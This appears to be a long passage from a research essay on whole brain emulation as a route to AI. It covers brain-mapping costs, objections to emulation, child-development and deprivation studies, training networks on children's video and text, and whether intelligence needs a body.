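The male fly's map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. That is about half an hour for each of its 166,700 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original 1986 worm connectome cost $16,500 a neuron in today's money, including slicing, scanning, tracing and checking, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 a neuron. The *at a glance* summary projects about $1 a neuron by 2030.

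The images take up enormous amounts of storage. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes ten nanometres wide, so at one byte per cube it fills a petabyte. A mouse's brain is nearly 500 cubic millimetres and a person's is more than a million. Applying these rates to whole brains gives:

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Labour at the fly's rate | 18,500 years | 23 million years |
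| Map at $100 a neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Map at $1 a neuron | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Raw images | 500 petabytes | over 1 million petabytes |
| Memory to run the model | 1–2 terabytes | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |
| Speed to run it in real time | 10¹⁴–10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

These cost estimates are probably too low for mapping mammal brains, whose neurons are larger and have more connections. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, finished in 2025, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is about 4,400 synapses per neuron, compared with 750 in the fly. The piece is only 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. In a similar piece of human cortex, reviewers took more than three and a half hours per neuron to correct the software's errors, seven times as long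 as in the fly, and had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

A price of $1 a neuron by 2030 would also require a hundredfold fall in about five years, when the previous fall of that size took almost forty. There are reasons to expect faster progress now. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes protein barcodes that make each neuron light up in its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google tool that can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, proofreading one cubic millimetre would take 1.7 years and a mouse's brain around 800, but the work could be split among many computers.

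Better software wouldn't speed up the microscopes. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses, might cut this to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion. But that would require combining the best staining method with much faster optics that don't yet resolve enough detail. Mapping a mouse brain looks like a large but affordable project, whereas mapping a human brain would be among the most expensive in the history of science, at least at present prices.

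### The worm that nobody has uploaded

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring forty years ago and have since mapped about ten individuals. If a wiring map were enough, someone should have emulated the worm by now. According to the 2026 memo, the most advanced attempt is BAAIWorm, which reproduces basic movements. It can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

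A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes. It also leaves out most of the chemistry. Neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons respond to their inputs, and in the worm they can affect every neuron and synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. The same wiring can therefore produce different behaviour in a hungry animal and a well-fed one. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but very little of this chemistry. Expansion microscopy can identify four to six kinds of molecule in one pass, and perhaps twenty in repeated passes, but nervous systems use hundreds of modulating signals.

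Attempts to emulate the worm have been discouraging, but they don't prove that emulation is impossible. Researchers have never had a full set of measurements for any one worm. Zanichelli and colleagues want to collect wiring, chemistry and activity data from the same animals, and to use light to switch on neurons one at a time while recording how the others respond. They could then measure directly how one neuron influences another, instead of guessing from the anatomy. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the lack of a digital worm is partly due to how little effort has gone into building one.

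The rules by which synapses change are harder to measure. Scientists understand quite well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but learning changes the strength of synapses over minutes and hours, and the wiring over days. Microscopy that destroys the tissue can capture each synapse only once, so most models keep the connections fixed. The memo suggests that a human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes before its inability to form memories became noticeable.

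This is the most serious gap for anyone who wants superintelligence. A copy meant to do research has to be able to learn, but it could be a generic human with errors in its personality. It wouldn't have to preserve a particular person's memories and character, as a copy meant to make someone immortal would. In one early result described by Januszewski and Jain, a study of the elephantnose fish combined a map of part of the hindbrain with other data to produce what they call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. The model covers one specialised circuit that helps the fish process its own signals.

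### Mandelbaum's objection

*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) argues that the connectome, which leaves out the brain's chemistry, doesn't determine a person's state of mind. A drug can make someone calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing the connectome. Supporters of emulation could reply that the mind depends on processes below the level of the neuron. But then they would have to copy far more, possibly every molecule, and the project would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

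The other possibility is that consciousness depends on biology, as the philosopher Ned Block has argued. If so, no software copy would be conscious, however detailed. Mandelbaum considers Block's theory one of the few serious ones available, though he doesn't claim it is right. He thinks it matters for superintelligence as well as immortality, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. An upload without feelings might have no desires, in which case even a billion of them would have no reason to work on anything.

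The best reply to the argument about chemistry is that Sandberg and Bostrom never relied on wiring alone. Level 5 of their scheme includes the state of modulation in each part of a neuron, and level 6 adds the concentrations of the chemicals. Going from level 5 to level 6 takes 1,000 times the computation and 100 times the memory, which is still far less than copying every molecule would take. Mandelbaum also says that builders would need to know more if they worked at a lower level. They would need more data, but Sandberg and Bostrom argue that they would need less understanding, because the physics of small parts is simpler than the functions of brain regions. His objection succeeds against people who think a connectome is enough, but Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap already includes the chemistry, so the remaining problem is how to measure it.

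The argument about feelings has less force against emulation as a route to superintelligence. A model that reproduces every causal step between a person's interest in a problem and the work that follows will do the work, whether or not it feels interested. If feelings have a physical effect that the model leaves out, its behaviour should go wrong, and comparing it with living brains should reveal the fault. A machine that behaves exactly like a motivated scientist would produce the science even if, as Mandelbaum might answer, it had no real beliefs or desires.

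### How would anyone fix a faulty copy?

Steven Byrnes accepts that a perfect copy would work, but thinks people are unlikely to make one without first reverse-engineering the brain. Neurons can store information in many ways besides the strength of their synapses, including changes in which genes are active. Modellers can't include everything, and unless they know what a mechanism is for, they can't tell whether it is safe to leave out. For example, anyone who copied only the wiring diagram of Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit would have missed the stray electrical effects it relied on.

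Suppose a human emulation starts up and produces something like a seizure. The fault might be in the tracing, in the strength of one type of synapse, or in a chemical that nobody measured. An engineer with a theory of how the cortex works would have some idea where to look, but someone with only a parts list would have to check thousands of possibilities.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the Oxford workshop, made a related criticism in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He said the workshop's white paper was not really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data. It didn't explain how to work out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs, a problem engineers call system identification.

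Zanichelli and colleagues propose to solve this problem in small animals. If researchers can measure everything in a worm, a fly and a young zebrafish, they may find reliable rules for predicting how a neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry. They could then apply the rules to mammals, where recording every neuron will remain impossible for the foreseeable future. This would take much less understanding than Byrnes has in mind, because nobody would need to know what a circuit is for. Builders could also test each type of neuron separately, instead of diagnosing every fault from the behaviour of a whole brain. The plan seems reasonable for the fast responses of neurons, but it is much less certain that rules from a fly will hold for human cells, or that researchers can find the rules of learning this way. One option in the 2026 memo is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then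 examine their molecules. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

### Would half an emulation be enough for AI?

If emulation requires knowing the brain's learning rules, its builders will have to find the same rules that brain-like AGI researchers are looking for. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI therefore oppose research on emulation, even though they would welcome a finished human upload. They expect researchers to solve the problem one part at a time over many years. Somebody might discover how the cortex learns long before anyone can scan a whole human brain or model its hormones, and an AI company could use that discovery immediately without needing the other parts.

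A company could also fill the gaps with ordinary machine learning. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2024 with a model of the fly's visual system. The connectome gave them the wiring of 64 cell types, and they trained the unknown settings until the network could perform a visual task. The trained network predicted the activity of real neurons, which makes it a success for neuroscience. But a company that trained a partial model of a human brain would care only whether it was useful, and training a network to be useful is easier than making it faithful to a person. The result would be a powerful AI that had some human parts but might not have human values.

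Byrnes also expects people to understand the brain's learning method before they can upload anyone, and he fears what they will build with it. But he thinks connectomics would reduce the danger. In his view, researchers can find the cortex's learning method without a complete wiring map, but a map would help them a great deal to understand the many specialised circuits of the steering system. Those circuits produce the social instincts that he most wants engineers to understand before anyone builds a brain-like AGI.

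His distinction is plausible, since a connectome records wiring at a single moment and reveals little about how synapses change. The elephantnose fish is a small piece of evidence against it, because a wiring map helped explain how one of the fish's circuits learns. The possible speed-up also looks small at present levels of spending. The 2026 memo estimates that investing $100 million in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day on average, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. That average can still include a small chance of a large effect, and if Byrnes is right that one undiscovered learning method separates today's AI from something far more efficient, most of the risk lies in that small chance.

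## How far does a human-like learner depend on its upbringing?

Whether researchers find the brain's learning method in a wiring map or through better theory, they will have a learner that knows almost nothing. Children are the only such learners to have reached human-level intelligence, and they all had years of help from other people. The best evidence of how much help a digital newborn would need comes from children who got less than usual.

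### Experience that has to come in time

A critical period is a stage of development in which some experience must occur if an ability is to develop normally. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel discovered the best-known example in the 1960s by sewing one of a newborn kitten's eyes shut for about three months. When they opened it, the eye was healthy but the kitten was practically blind in it, because hardly any cells in the visual cortex still responded to it and most responded only to the other eye. At four or five weeks of age, a few days of closure were enough to shift the cells' responses toward the open eye, while months of closure in an adult cat had almost no effect.

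Some babies are born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Richard Le Grand and colleagues (2001) tested 14 people who had such cataracts removed between two and six months of age. At least nine years later, they still had trouble telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features. Other abilities can develop much later. Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested five patients in India who first saw properly between the ages of 8 and 17. Right after surgery, they could hardly pick out by sight an object they had just felt, but those tested again improved greatly within days or weeks.

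A machine might have critical periods even without the mechanism that seems to close them in animal brains. Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues (2002) made the visual cortex of adult rats changeable again by using an enzyme to dissolve the mesh of molecules that forms around mature neurons. An engineer could leave out anything like that mesh, but Alessandro Achille and colleagues (2019) found something like a critical period in ordinary artificial networks, which have no such mechanism. They trained networks on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never caught up with those trained on sharp pictures from the start. Early training apparently settles part of a network's organisation, which is hard to undo with later training. Unlike parents, though, engineers can go back to a copy saved before the mistake.

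### Institutions and foster families

The strongest evidence on upbringing as a whole comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. Around 2000, Romania's state institutions housed many thousands of young children. The children had food and shelter, but one carer might look after a dozen of them and had little time to talk or play. In *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) studied 136 of these children, aged 6 to 31 months when the trial began. The researchers chose half at random to move to foster families, whom the project recruited and paid because Bucharest had almost no foster care. The other half continued with the usual care.

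At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group and 73 in the group that received the usual care. Children from the same city who had always lived with their families averaged 109. The foster children who moved earliest generally did best:

| Age at placement | Score at 42 months | IQ at 54 months |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 94 | 85 |
| 18–24 months | 89 | 87 |
| 24–30 months | 80 | 78 |
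| Over 30 months | 80 | 72 |

Because the children who moved were chosen at random, the difference between the first two groups is good evidence that family care raised the children's IQ. Some children in the usual-care group later left the institutions, but the researchers still counted them in that group, so the comparison probably understates the benefit. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2022) found a gap of nine points at age 18. The effect of age at placement is less certain, because age at placement wasn't randomized and each row of the table covers few children.

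A British study of Romanian adoptees suggests that late recovery is possible. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) reported that children who had spent more than six months in an institution had high rates of low IQ at ages 6, 11 and 15, but normal rates as young adults. The study did not assign children at random, and they went to well-off families in another country. Neither study can separate the effects of too little conversation and play from those of the stress of neglect, which can harm a growing brain directly. A digital learner would have no stress hormones unless someone added them, but it would still need whatever the foster parents taught.

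### Deaf children without an early language

More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom know no sign language. A child who can't hear speech and meets no signers may grow up in a loving home and still reach school age with hardly any language. Researchers can therefore study the effects of lacking language separately from the effects of lacking care.

Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi (2002) compared two groups of deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language at similar ages, in later childhood. One group had been born deaf and had had little language until then. The other had grown up hearing and speaking English before illness made them deaf. After many years of signing, the second group understood complex sentences much better. On a test of English grammar, deaf people who had signed since infancy did about as well as hearing people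 who had learned English as a second language, while deaf people without an early language did badly. An early language therefore helps people learn a later one, even if one is spoken and the other signed.

Missing early language harms some abilities more than others. Jeffery Braden's 1994 review found that deaf people's average IQ on nonverbal tests was close to the hearing average. Many of them had learned some language early, but the result still suggests that much reasoning about shapes and patterns develops without a full language. A brain-like learner that missed early language might solve problems well but be very hard to teach.

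Schooling also affects IQ. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Each additional year of education raised IQ by one to five points, depending on how the studies had ruled out the possibility that brighter children stay at school longer. Some of the best studies used changes in the law. When Norway made children stay at school for two more years, the IQ of young men rose by 3.7 points per extra year. These gains may come from particular skills that help people do well on the tests, and they can't be multiplied by twelve to estimate the IQ of an unschooled person. But they show that IQ tests, though meant to measure general ability, partly measure what a person has been taught.

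### A language that children made

Nicaragua provides the best evidence that children need less teaching than these studies suggest. Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from each other and communicated with their families through home-made gestures. A special school opened in Managua in 1977, and a few years later it and a new vocational school together had about 400 deaf pupils. The teachers tried to teach spoken Spanish and lip-reading, mostly without success. But the pupils combined their gestures into a common system in the playground and on the bus. Younger children who arrived later learned this system and turned it into a grammatical language that no adult had known before.

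Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) recorded part of this change. They showed people a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a hill. Nicaraguans who could hear usually made one gesture for both the rolling and the descent as they described it in Spanish. The oldest signers also mostly expressed both at once. Signers who had joined the school later tended to make one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Once the two were separate, signers could combine each with other signs, and combining signs in this way is a basic property of human language.

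These children invented grammar while surrounded by other people. They had gestures from home, the gestures of hearing people around them, families who looked after them, and above all hundreds of other children to talk to every day. Later arrivals also learned from the older pupils' signing. Deaf Nicaraguans who never joined this community kept their home-made gestures, which have some regular structure but haven't grown into a full language.

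Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested four such adults on numbers. All four handled money and lived among people who count. Yet when shown more than three objects, they often failed to hold up the right number of fingers or to lay out a matching set. They could approximate but had no way to be exact. Counting is evidently an invention that a person has to pick up from others, even though it feels like a natural ability to anyone who learned it at three.

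This is fairly encouraging for an engineer. If a brain-like learner has the right starting equipment, a group of copies might develop a way to communicate without anyone designing one, though an isolated copy probably would not. A group of newborns also probably would not produce arithmetic as quickly as the Managua pupils produced grammar.

### How much belongs to the culture?

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human ability rests mainly on cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that each generation copies from the last and improves a little. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition of 1860–61, whose members ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably and ate a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared in a particular way. The explorers ate it without fully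 preparing it and grew weaker even though their stomachs were full. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

The essay *Limits to Learning* extends Henrich's argument and applies it to AI. It claims that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and people is "small to none", and that people pulled ahead because evolution gave them an urge to imitate. An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) offers partial support. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. On problems about space, quantities and causes, both groups got about 68% right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored 74% and the chimpanzees 36%.

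But if culture were nearly the whole explanation, a chimpanzee raised like a human child should learn to talk. Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua with their baby son for nine months in the early 1930s. Gua learned to obey many spoken requests but never said a word, and later attempts to teach apes sign language produced vocabularies but little or no grammar. A defender of the essay could answer that apes lack the instinct to imitate, but that instinct is part of the brain's design. Human intelligence seems to need both the design and the culture, so recovering the design would be only part of the work.

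Steven Byrnes draws the opposite lesson in *Foom & Doom 1* from the fact that one brain design invented both farming and rockets. He argues that humanity as a whole had no teachers, so a population of brain-like AIs should not strictly need any either. This is true, but it took our species about 300,000 years, and people began farming only in the last 12,000 or so. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have been born. If each had lived for thirty years with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they would have performed about 10³⁵ FLOP in total, some 200 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. Very little of that went into inventing anything, so a deliberate effort could need far less. Still, a design that takes little computation to train for one lifetime loses much of its advantage if it has to rediscover arithmetic and metalworking first.

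### The library is already open

A machine can avoid most of this history because people have written so much of it down. *Limits to Learning* compares the first stage of a language model's training to the stage in which a child imitates its elders. Language models have learned algebra, law and several programming languages this way, without parents or teachers in the ordinary sense. A brain-like AI would get the culture that humanity took 300,000 years to build for little more than the price of storing it.

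Some of that inheritance is not written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. He found that no team succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that every successful team had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Those people often did not know which details mattered. Videos, source code and recorded meetings now capture more of this tacit knowledge than journal articles did, though probably less for manual skills than for programming.

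Children learn to read several years after they learn to talk, and they use what they know about people and objects to make sense of the words. Language models skip these steps, but they use a different learning method and far more text than a person ever reads. Nobody knows whether the brain's method would work on text from the start. If it would, the machine's upbringing could consist of well-chosen books. Otherwise, engineers would first have to give it something like a toddler's experience.

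### A childhood on video

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that engineers imitate a child's mind and then educate it. Researchers can now test a modest version of his idea by training today's networks on recordings of what children see and hear. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video, with 37,500 transcribed utterances, from a boy who wore a head-mounted camera for a few hours a week from 6 to 25 months of age. The video covered about 1% of his waking life in that time.

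Their system has one network for pictures and one for sentences, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more alike when a picture and a sentence occurred at the same moment, and less alike when they did not. The researchers tested the system by giving it a word such as "crib" and four pictures to choose from. With pictures from the boy's own videos, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers trained the system on shuffled sentences that no longer matched the pictures, its score fell almost to chance, which shows that it had learned from what the boy saw while people spoke.

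It did much worse with unfamiliar pictures, scoring 34.7% on photographs of single objects against a white background, compared with 99.4% for CLIP. Toddlers manage this kind of test, and by 18 to 24 months they understand about 300 words on average. Still, the result shows that simple association can get word learning started, even from a small sample of one child's life.

One boy's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) repeated the work with about 500 hours of recordings from three children, using software to transcribe 266,000 utterances. Models trained on each child's recordings learned links between words and objects, and could apply some of them to the other children's videos. Changing the network's design made only a modest difference. The choice of child mattered more, partly because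 what people said matched what the camera recorded more closely in some homes than in others.

A larger experiment had worse results. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two standard designs on BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of video from young children's head cameras. One design matches pictures with sentences, much as Vong's did, and the other writes captions. The researchers also trained both designs on other material with a similar number of pictures and sentences. They then tested whether each trained model could match words and simple sentences with the right picture, where guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

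| Training material | Matching design | Caption-writing design |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Existing models trained on enormous amounts of web data scored between 79% and 93%. Differences between the tests may explain why the results from children's video seem to contradict Vong's. Lin and colleagues used new images and included rare words and grammar. On new images, Vong's system had also covered only about 13% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 49% on familiar images. The matching design of Lin and colleagues covered about 7%.

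The main difficulty seems to be that people seldom describe what a child is looking at. A parent may talk about lunch while the camera points at a shoe. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving some of the photographs the wrong captions. The matching design still scored 64.6% with half the captions wrong and 61.2% with three-quarters wrong. It fell to chance only when all of them were wrong. This network can evidently learn from very noisy data, so useful pairs must be extremely rare in children's video, at least in the form the network receives.

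### What a different design learned from the same children

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) used almost the same recordings in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* and got a far better result on a different problem. Their network uses only the video, not the speech. It is given one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, and the visible patches of the second show how they have moved, so the network learns to treat appearance and motion separately.

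The researchers then use the trained network to answer questions about the scene. To find the edges of a cup, they shift one small patch of it and have the network predict the next frame. Whatever moves with the patch in the prediction is treated as part of the cup. Using similar methods, the system judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy, and got nearly everything right in a test of how objects move when a hand pushes, lifts or releases them. It came close to specialised systems trained on human labels. A version trained on only 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it received each clip only once, in roughly the order the child lived them.

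Design made a large difference. V-JEPA2, an existing video model, did well on the physical test after its normal training but poorly after training on the children's video. Hiding equal parts of both frames also made Aw's network perform much worse. This is good evidence that a better-designed learner can get more from a child's experience. But the researchers wrote the procedures for finding edges and depth themselves, and they suggest that evolution may have built similar ones into the brain. The system also has no vocabulary, and its tests do not cover whether it can keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, which babies begin to do in their first year. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trains a model from scratch on infants' recordings and then trains it further on the test tasks, so its scores partly reflect teaching that no infant receives.

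### A child's ration of text

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how much language a network can learn from text alone. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main tracks, which limit the training text to 100 million words and 10 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

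Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that the best language models score 81% on grammar tests after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Those scores are close to those of individual people, who agree with the expected answers a little under 90% of the time, but the models fail on harder grammar. They do barely better than chance at turning statements into questions, and increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words doesn't help. Children handle such sentences much as adults do by about age five, when they have heard some 50 million words.

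The models also train on the same text repeatedly. The 86% model dates from 2024, when entrants could repeat the material without limit. The organisers have since limited them to about ten passes. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May was 80.75%, with about 100 million words of training text. The limit may explain part of the difference, though the contest was still open at that point.

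Other abilities lag much further behind grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 10-million-word track as it stood on 8 September. The leading model, produced by an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine, scored 42.25 overall, against 41.80 for the best outside entry. The ten models in the paper's comparison scored 17% to 29% on keeping track of objects that someone moves between containers, and 36% to 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing gives 37.5%. A toddler learns such things by handling cups and boxes, and ten million words evidently don't replace that experience for these networks.

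Real speech to children is harder to collect than text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families in the BabyView collection. Together the families provided only 2.8 million tokens, less than a child hears in its first few years. The best model scored 67% on a simple grammar test where guessing gives 50%, and showed almost no knowledge of the world. Some families' speech produced better models than others', even after accounting for the amount of speech. Feng and colleagues link this to the variety of the language and to how parents and children took turns, but they searched 175 features with only 25 training sets, so some of these links may be due to chance.

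Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training language models on speech addressed to children. Models trained on 4.3 million words of it got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. If parents talk in a way that is specially suited to how children learn, these models are not using the features that make it suitable.

Standard networks trained on a human amount of language also lack the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which makes large language models quick to teach. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the circuits for this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, whereas a person encounters perhaps 200 million by adulthood.

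### Is the design at fault, or is the child missing?

When a network learns an ability from a child's data, it proves that the data contained enough to learn it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have a worse learning method than the child, or the recording may leave out something the child had. Aw and colleagues improved the result by changing the network's design, and Lin and colleagues by changing the data, so both explanations are probably partly true.

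A head camera misses much of a child's experience. Lin and colleagues suggest that learners may need to follow a speaker's gaze and pointing, connect words with actions and their effects, and link speech to earlier or upcoming events. The camera shows roughly where the child's head points but not exactly where the eyes look, and it doesn't record what the hands feel.

Babies learn badly from recordings. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) had nine-month-old American babies play with Mandarin speakers in twelve short sessions. Afterwards the babies could distinguish two Mandarin speech sounds that English doesn't use. Other babies watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers for the same length of time and learned nothing measurable. So a network that fails to learn language from 863 hours of video may be failing at something babies can't do either.

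Children also choose what to learn about. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy car that seemed to pass through a solid wall or float in the air. The babies learned more about a surprising object than about one that behaved normally. They tended to bang the car that had passed through the wall and drop the one that had floated, which are sensible tests of what they had seen. Older children can also ask questions. Michelle Chouinard (2007) studied recorded conversations of four children and found that, while talking with adults, they asked more than 70 questions an hour to get information.

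Recordings preserve some of the benefit of choosing what to look at. Sven Bambach and colleagues (2018) put cameras on toddlers and parents who were playing with the same toys, and trained networks to recognise the toys. The toddlers' video was better training material, because toddlers hold things close and turn them around. But a toddler turns a toy to find out what that toddler doesn't yet know. A network trained on the video gets the views the toddler needed, perhaps long before or long after they would be useful to the network. *Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models* takes a step away from fixed recordings by moving a simulated observer around a house, so that a network sees the same objects repeatedly from slightly different places. Whether a learner has to do the moving itself is a separate question about bodies.

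In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues introduced a track to the BabyLM contest in which a small model could write text and get feedback from a larger one. The winning team had its model finish stories, which a teacher model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. This worked, but not as well as training on ordinary text. The teachers were fairly small models themselves, and scoring stories is a poor imitation of a parent who names whatever a child has just picked up. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a standard network needs only some interaction with a teacher to learn like a child.

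Researchers could separate the two explanations with two identical networks and a simulated house. One network would choose where to look, what to pick up and when to ask questions. The other would receive a recording of everything the first experienced. If the first learned much more, even a vast archive of recordings from children's lives would be a poor way to train a brain-like AI, which would need surroundings that respond to it. If both did equally badly, the more likely cause would be the learning method, or something the networks lacked before training.

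## Does general intelligence need a body?

A learner that chooses what to look at and pick up needs eyes and hands of some kind, real or simulated. Many researchers go further and argue that a mind could never become generally intelligent without embodiment, which means having a body through which it senses and acts on the world. Their argument combines four separate claims: that a body is necessary to develop intelligence, to keep it afterwards, to understand words about the physical world, and to act skilfully in that world.

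These claims have different consequences for engineers. If only skilful action requires a body, a company could add a body at the end of training or leave it out. If development requires one, a brain-like AGI would need a body from the start, but an emulation of an adult might not.

### Insects first, reason later

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known engineering case for bodies in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), arguing from the timeline of evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, the forerunners of the great apes 18 million years ago, and writing only about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and survive, so engineers should begin with complete robots as capable as insects. His robot Allen had no central model of the world. One layer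 of control steered it away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The lower layers could work without the ones above them.

How long an ability took to evolve is a doubtful measure of how hard it is to build, though, because evolution has no goals and reasoning may have been of little use for survival. AI has also developed in the opposite order, with language models passing law exams when robots still couldn't reliably clear a table. Brooks may be right about how animals became intelligent, but engineers have evidently found another way to produce at least some of the same abilities.

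The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser (2005) drew six lessons for AI from babies: use several senses at once, develop gradually, be physical, explore, be social and learn a language. When a baby shakes a rattle, it feels, sees and hears the same event, so each sense can help train the others without a teacher. Babies also learn things by exploring that nobody planned to teach them. If a ribbon connects a baby's ankle to a mobile, the baby soon discovers that kicking moves the mobile, and kicks more.

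An experiment by Jessica Sommerville and colleagues (2005) shows that acting can teach babies something that watching doesn't. They gave three-month-olds, who are too young to grasp things well, mittens that stuck to toys. Babies who had used the mittens then reacted when another person switched to reaching for a different toy, while babies who had not yet used them didn't. But this only shows how babies normally learn. To find out whether a mind could develop in another way, researchers have to study animals and people who missed the usual experience.

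### Kittens in a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) studied ten pairs of kittens. Eight of the pairs lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, and then spent three hours a day in a lit carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola. Both saw much the same striped walls, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

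After about thirty hours, the walking kittens blinked at approaching objects and stretched out their paws when lowered towards a table. They consistently avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over an apparent drop. The passengers failed these tests and chose the deep and shallow sides about equally often.

In *Position*, an appeal for embodied AI, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) cite the kittens as evidence that interaction is vital to cognitive abilities. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested a bodily skill, using sight to guide movement, and the passengers acquired it within days once they could run around in the light. Richard Walk and colleagues (1988) found that kittens could learn to judge depth without walking if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. The passengers in the carousel may have lacked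 a reason to pay attention as well as control over their movements.

### Children who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but leaves the senses largely intact. Children with severe forms never walk, and some never sit up without support, so they grow up with very little ability to act on the world. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave 96 patients aged 6 to 18 a test of reasoning about patterns. The patients' average IQ was 109.6, compared with 107.3 for 45 healthy siblings and 104.1 for 59 other healthy children.

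That average included patients with milder forms of the disease, some of whom could walk. Graziela Polido and colleagues (2017) used eye tracking to test 12 children with the most severe form. These children were slower than healthy children at matching pictures and made more mistakes. This may mean that early movement matters after all, but children who depend on breathing machines also miss a lot of play and schooling, which could explain the result too.

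People born without arms provide a more specific test. According to one theory, we understand what other people's hands are doing by simulating the action in the parts of our own brain that control our hands. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) studied five people whose arms had been missing or severely shortened since birth. Despite some variation between them, these people could recognise, predict and remember other people's arm movements as efficiently as people with typical arms.

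So children can develop normal intelligence with far less movement than Smith and Gasser's lessons might suggest. They still have a good deal of bodily experience, because they see, hear and feel, can usually move their eyes and mouths, and can ask someone to bring a toy closer. A brain-like learner may therefore need rich senses and some way to influence what happens next, but it probably doesn't need to walk or use its hands.

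### Could a mind begin without senses?

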